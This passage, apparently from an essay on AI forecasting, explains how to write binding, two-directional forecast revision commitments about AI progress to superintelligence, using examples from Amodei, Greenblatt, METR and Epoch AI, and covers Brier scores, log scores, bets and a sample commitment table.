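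A vague proposition can create a dispute even between people who are trying to be clear. In the summary of *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) writes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert. Patel puts Erdil at about 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. In the conversation itself, Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, by November 2029, AI research will speed up enough to make about ten years' worth of progress in six months. If that happened in mid-2029 but AI still trailed experts in some fields, Erdil's event would have occurred and the one in the summary would not.

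Readers can't tell how far a forecast has moved unless it started with a stated probability. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". This suggests a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, later than Anthropic's original one. But "likely" and "expect" could each mean 55% or 90%, so the change might be a large revision or just a different choice of words.

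The judge should have no forecast at stake and should agree to the wording beforehand. A company is a poor judge of its own progress. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Any penalty should be for failing to publish the promised revision, not for making a wrong forecast. Otherwise only people with vague forecasts would sign up. Greenblatt worries that his criticism of one of Amodei's predictions could discourage people from making specific ones, and has promised to praise AI company chief executives who make meaningful short-term predictions.

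### Slowdowns and forecasts that change the outcome

If companies deliberately slow down, benchmark gains will shrink for reasons unrelated to the strength of the feedback loop. A forecaster should then suspend any revision based on those gains. The working proposition would still become less likely, because SAR would have less time to arrive before the deadline. If the proposition instead covered only a world without a slowdown, a long enough pause would void the forecast. The forecaster has to state in the commitment which of these applies.

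The commitment also has to define a slowdown, so that calls for one don't count. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic has sped up despite Amodei's calls to slow down. A workable definition might require that the leading developers' training compute grow less than half as fast as in 2026, and that a law, treaty or published company decision be the reason.

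A warning can also change what it predicts. Val foresaw that if *AI 2027* turned out wrong, its supporters could say that the scenario had gone viral and changed the course of events, and conclude that their strategy was working and should continue. This defence is sometimes legitimate, but if forecasters can always use it, no outcome will count against their forecast. They can prevent this by listing beforehand how the forecast could have an effect, such as through a particular bill or a company's decision to delay a model. If none of those things happens, they can't claim that the warning worked.

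Efforts to reduce AI risk can also speed AI up, and Val suspects that some past ones did. Nobody could reliably subtract such effects afterwards, so the judge should settle the proposition on what happened, without trying to correct for them.

### Hidden data, changed tests and moved definitions

A forecaster may never be able to check a rule that depends on a company's private figures. But METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk despite Anthropic's redactions. A forecaster can therefore ask an outside assessor a fixed question before the assessment starts, such as whether each ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort. The assessor would answer yes, no or unable to say.

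The rule also needs to specify how to revise the forecast if a company doesn't publish the figure. Suppose a company would withhold the figure 60% of the time if it were above 15%, and 30% of the time if it were below. Withholding it would then double the odds that the figure was above 15%. But not everything a company publishes is evasive. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

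An exact threshold can also make forecasters respond very differently to nearly identical evidence. One indicator in Anthropic's confidential August report implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public report put the speed-up below two, but according to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A rule that doubles a forecaster's odds at 2.00 would leave them unchanged at 1.97. Several smaller steps would reduce the difference, but each step adds a boundary for people to argue over.

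Benchmarks also change. In January 2026, METR updated its test suite to what Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls Time Horizon 1.1. A rule written the month before about "METR's time horizon" would not have specified which version counted. Forecasters should name the version and require that any replacement be tested on some of the same models, so that the judge can convert results between the two versions.

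Converting a threshold to a new version of the ECI is fairly easy because two reference models fix the index's scale. If a later version placed them at 50 and 90 instead of 130 and 150, each old point would equal two new ones, and a threshold of 30 points would become 60. If Epoch AI stopped publishing the index and nobody produced a comparable one, the rule would be void.

Forecasters can also change their definitions after the result is known. In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Seven months later he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimates that AI was writing about half of the code Anthropic merged into its shared software. Counting every script that someone ran once and threw away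 could bring the share close to 90%.

Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant or what counted as code, so each side could choose an interpretation that supported its view. Greenblatt, who also wrote that analysis, was hardly neutral, because he had predicted that Amodei would be wrong. He relied partly on private conversations that readers can't check.

Attaching a dated copy of a definition to the commitment keeps later changes to the definition from altering what the forecaster promised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy since its previous report. A forecaster who had promised to revise "when Anthropic crosses its threshold" would now have a different promise. If a better definition appears later, the judge can report the results under both, but only the original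 should trigger the revision.

### Revising in both directions

Val proposes that worried people reconsider if little happens, but doesn't propose that unworried people reconsider if a lot happens. A commitment to revise a forecast in only one direction is biased even if the forecaster keeps it.

The illustrative forecaster from earlier has a 30% chance of moving from 25% to 50% and a 70% chance of moving to 14%, depending on ECI gains in 2028. If they promised only the downward move and otherwise stayed at 25%, their forecast after the result would average 17.5%. Someone who expects to hold 17.5% on average but says 25% today is either overstating their current belief or planning to ignore good evidence.

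The AI Futures Project subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and said it tentatively planned to publish new forecasts every quarter. A regular schedule helps because forecasters who publish only after dramatic news tend to miss the quiet periods that should push their forecasts later.

A commitment can't list every observation that should change the forecast. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%. One of the main reasons was that AI had completed software projects that would take people months or years, when it could easily check its own work and needed few new ideas. He had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but they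 were about 20 times as long.

In Greenblatt's fast path, AI would usually complete huge, easily checked projects, such as rewriting a compiler from scratch, around October or November 2026, shortly before it automated all research engineering. By March, Claude had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself, but AI still showed poor judgment on less tidy work. A rule based only on the compiler milestone would have made Greenblatt revise his forecast much too far. He weighed the wider evidence and revised it more moderately, publishing the old and new probabilities, his reasons, the counterevidence and his own error.

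A commitment can allow for other evidence and still be binding. The forecaster first publishes the number the rule requires, then a second number that takes other evidence into account, with an estimate of that evidence's strength. If the rule requires 14% but the forecaster prefers to stay at 25%, the other evidence needs a likelihood ratio of about 2. Readers can then ask what justifies doubling the odds. Greenblatt's revision in April implies a ratio between 2 and 2.5.

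Greenblatt also calls his guesses "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they might change if he thought about them again. If someone's forecast varies between 20% and 30% from one week to the next, a promised move of three points can't be distinguished from that variation. A rule should use observations strong enough to move the forecast well beyond that range.

### Scoring forecasts with the Brier score

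The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. For one event, it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. For powerful AI by early 2027, Greenblatt's 6% and the 50% he assumed for Anthropic would score as follows:

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
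|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.884 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Greenblatt's forecast would do far worse than Anthropic's if powerful AI arrived on time, and moderately better if it didn't. Neither result would prove much, because events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time. Greenblatt makes the same point and says nobody should revise their views too much because of this prediction alone.

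Forecasters get their lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 25% and reports it has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625, or 0.188. Reporting 5% to seem level-headed would raise the expected score to 0.228, and reporting 50% to attract attention would raise it to 0.25.

Ignoring a revision rule also does little harm to a forecaster's expected score. If the forecaster at 25% moves to 50% or 14% as promised, the expected final score falls from 0.188 to 0.161. Someone who refuses to move gives up only that 0.027 improvement, and nobody will know the final score until the end of 2031. So the commitment needs some other penalty, and the forecaster should also make predictions about the milestones, which can be scored sooner. The forecaster gave faster ECI gains in 2028 a 30% chance. At the start of 2029,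 that prediction would score 0.49 if the faster gains had happened and 0.09 if they hadn't.

Greenblatt measured the dispute over code in bits instead, and estimated that he would have won a little over one bit from Amodei. A forecaster wins one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other person gave it. Greenblatt assumed that Amodei's prediction implied a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. To win one bit on that question alone, Greenblatt would have had to give failure a 70% chance. This logarithmic score penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.98, not much worse than the 0.90 of someone who gave it 5%, but loses more than two bits to that person.

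### What bets add

A bet makes people lose money if they are wrong and gives an opponent a reason to look for loopholes in the wording. It can also show whether people believe their stated probabilities. Suppose a believer gives the working proposition 50% and a sceptic gives it 20%. The believer could pay the sceptic $35 now for a promise of $100 if the proposition comes true. Each would expect to gain $15 by their own probabilities.

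But the believer would collect the winnings only after superintelligence existed. By then the believer might be dead, the sceptic might be unable to pay, or goods might be so plentiful that $100 hardly mattered. Suppose the believer thinks money would be worth a fifth as much in that world. The expected value of the possible $65 profit is then 0.5 × 65 × 0.2, or $6.50, against an expected loss of $17.50. The believer would pay at most about $17, and the sceptic wouldn't accept less than $20, so they can't agree on a bet. An observer who took the believer's highest price as a probability would conclude that the believer's forecast was 17%, when it was actually 50%.

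One solution is for the sceptic to pay the believer $100 now, and for the believer to repay $200 in January 2032 if the proposition is false. The sceptic expects to receive $160 on average, compared with about $128 from saving the $100 for five years at 5% interest. The believer expects to repay $100 on average and can use the money in the meantime. But a believer who expects the world to change completely might spend the money and be unable to repay it. Putting it in a locked account would protect the sceptic but stop the believer from using it.

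They could instead bet on a milestone that comes while money probably still matters. Suppose both think that faster ECI gains in 2028 have a 60% chance if the working proposition is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The believer gives the milestone a 40% chance and the sceptic 28%. If the believer pays the sceptic $34 now in return for $100 if the milestone is reached, each expects to gain only $6. The earlier bet is easier to settle, but they disagree less about the milestone than about the proposition itself.

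### A weak promise rewritten

A typical weak promise is to "seriously rethink" the possibility of a short takeoff if AI progress still seems normal at the end of 2028. The forecaster could keep this promise by thinking for an afternoon and changing nothing. A stronger version would specify all of the following:

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Proposition | Before the end of 2031, AI passes from SAR to superintelligence in a year or less. The forecaster attaches dated definitions of both milestones. |
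| Starting probability | 25% on December 5, 2026 |
| Observation | The best ECI score rises by at least 30 points during 2028, while the training compute of the three developers with the best scores grows no faster than in 2026. |
| Source and date | Epoch AI's figures for both, as they stand on January 31, 2029 |
| Judge | A named person with no public forecast on the question and no ties to an AI company, plus a named substitute |
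| Revision | To 50% if both conditions hold, and to 14% if either fails |
| Void conditions | Epoch AI has stopped publishing either figure and no comparable one exists, or a slowdown meets the definition in the commitment. |
| Other evidence | The forecaster publishes the required number first, then any different number with reasons and a likelihood ratio. |
| Publication | On a public page with an archived copy, within 14 days of the judge's decision |
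| Cost | The judge holds $1,000 of the forecaster's money, and gives it to a charity chosen by a critic if the revised forecast is late. |

The 14% in this rule covers two different results. ECI scores might rise by 30 points because developers bought far more chips, which would be little evidence for or against the proposition. A forecaster who gave that result a 10% chance whether or not the proposition was true could promise to stay at 25% if it happened. To keep their expected forecast at 25%, they would then have to fall to 12.5% if the score rose by less than 30 points. Adding this case makes the rule fairer but gives the judge more to decide.

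A sceptic who starts at 10% can sign almost the same document. With the same likelihood ratios, the sceptic would move to 25% if both conditions held and to 5% otherwise. The sceptic might object that a new training method could produce such gains without strengthening the feedback loop. The sceptic should account for that possibility now, before anyone knows the result. Raising the chance of the gains under gradual progress from 20% to 30%, for example, would change the revised forecasts to 18% and 6%. The sceptic couldn't then cite a new training method in 2029 as a reason not to revise, because the commitment would already allow for one.

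Neither set of numbers depends on whether SAR has arrived by January 2029. If it hasn't, both forecasters should lower their probabilities further, and the believer should probably lower theirs more if they had expected SAR early. So each should add a second pair of figures to the commitment, to use if the judge finds no good evidence of SAR by that date.
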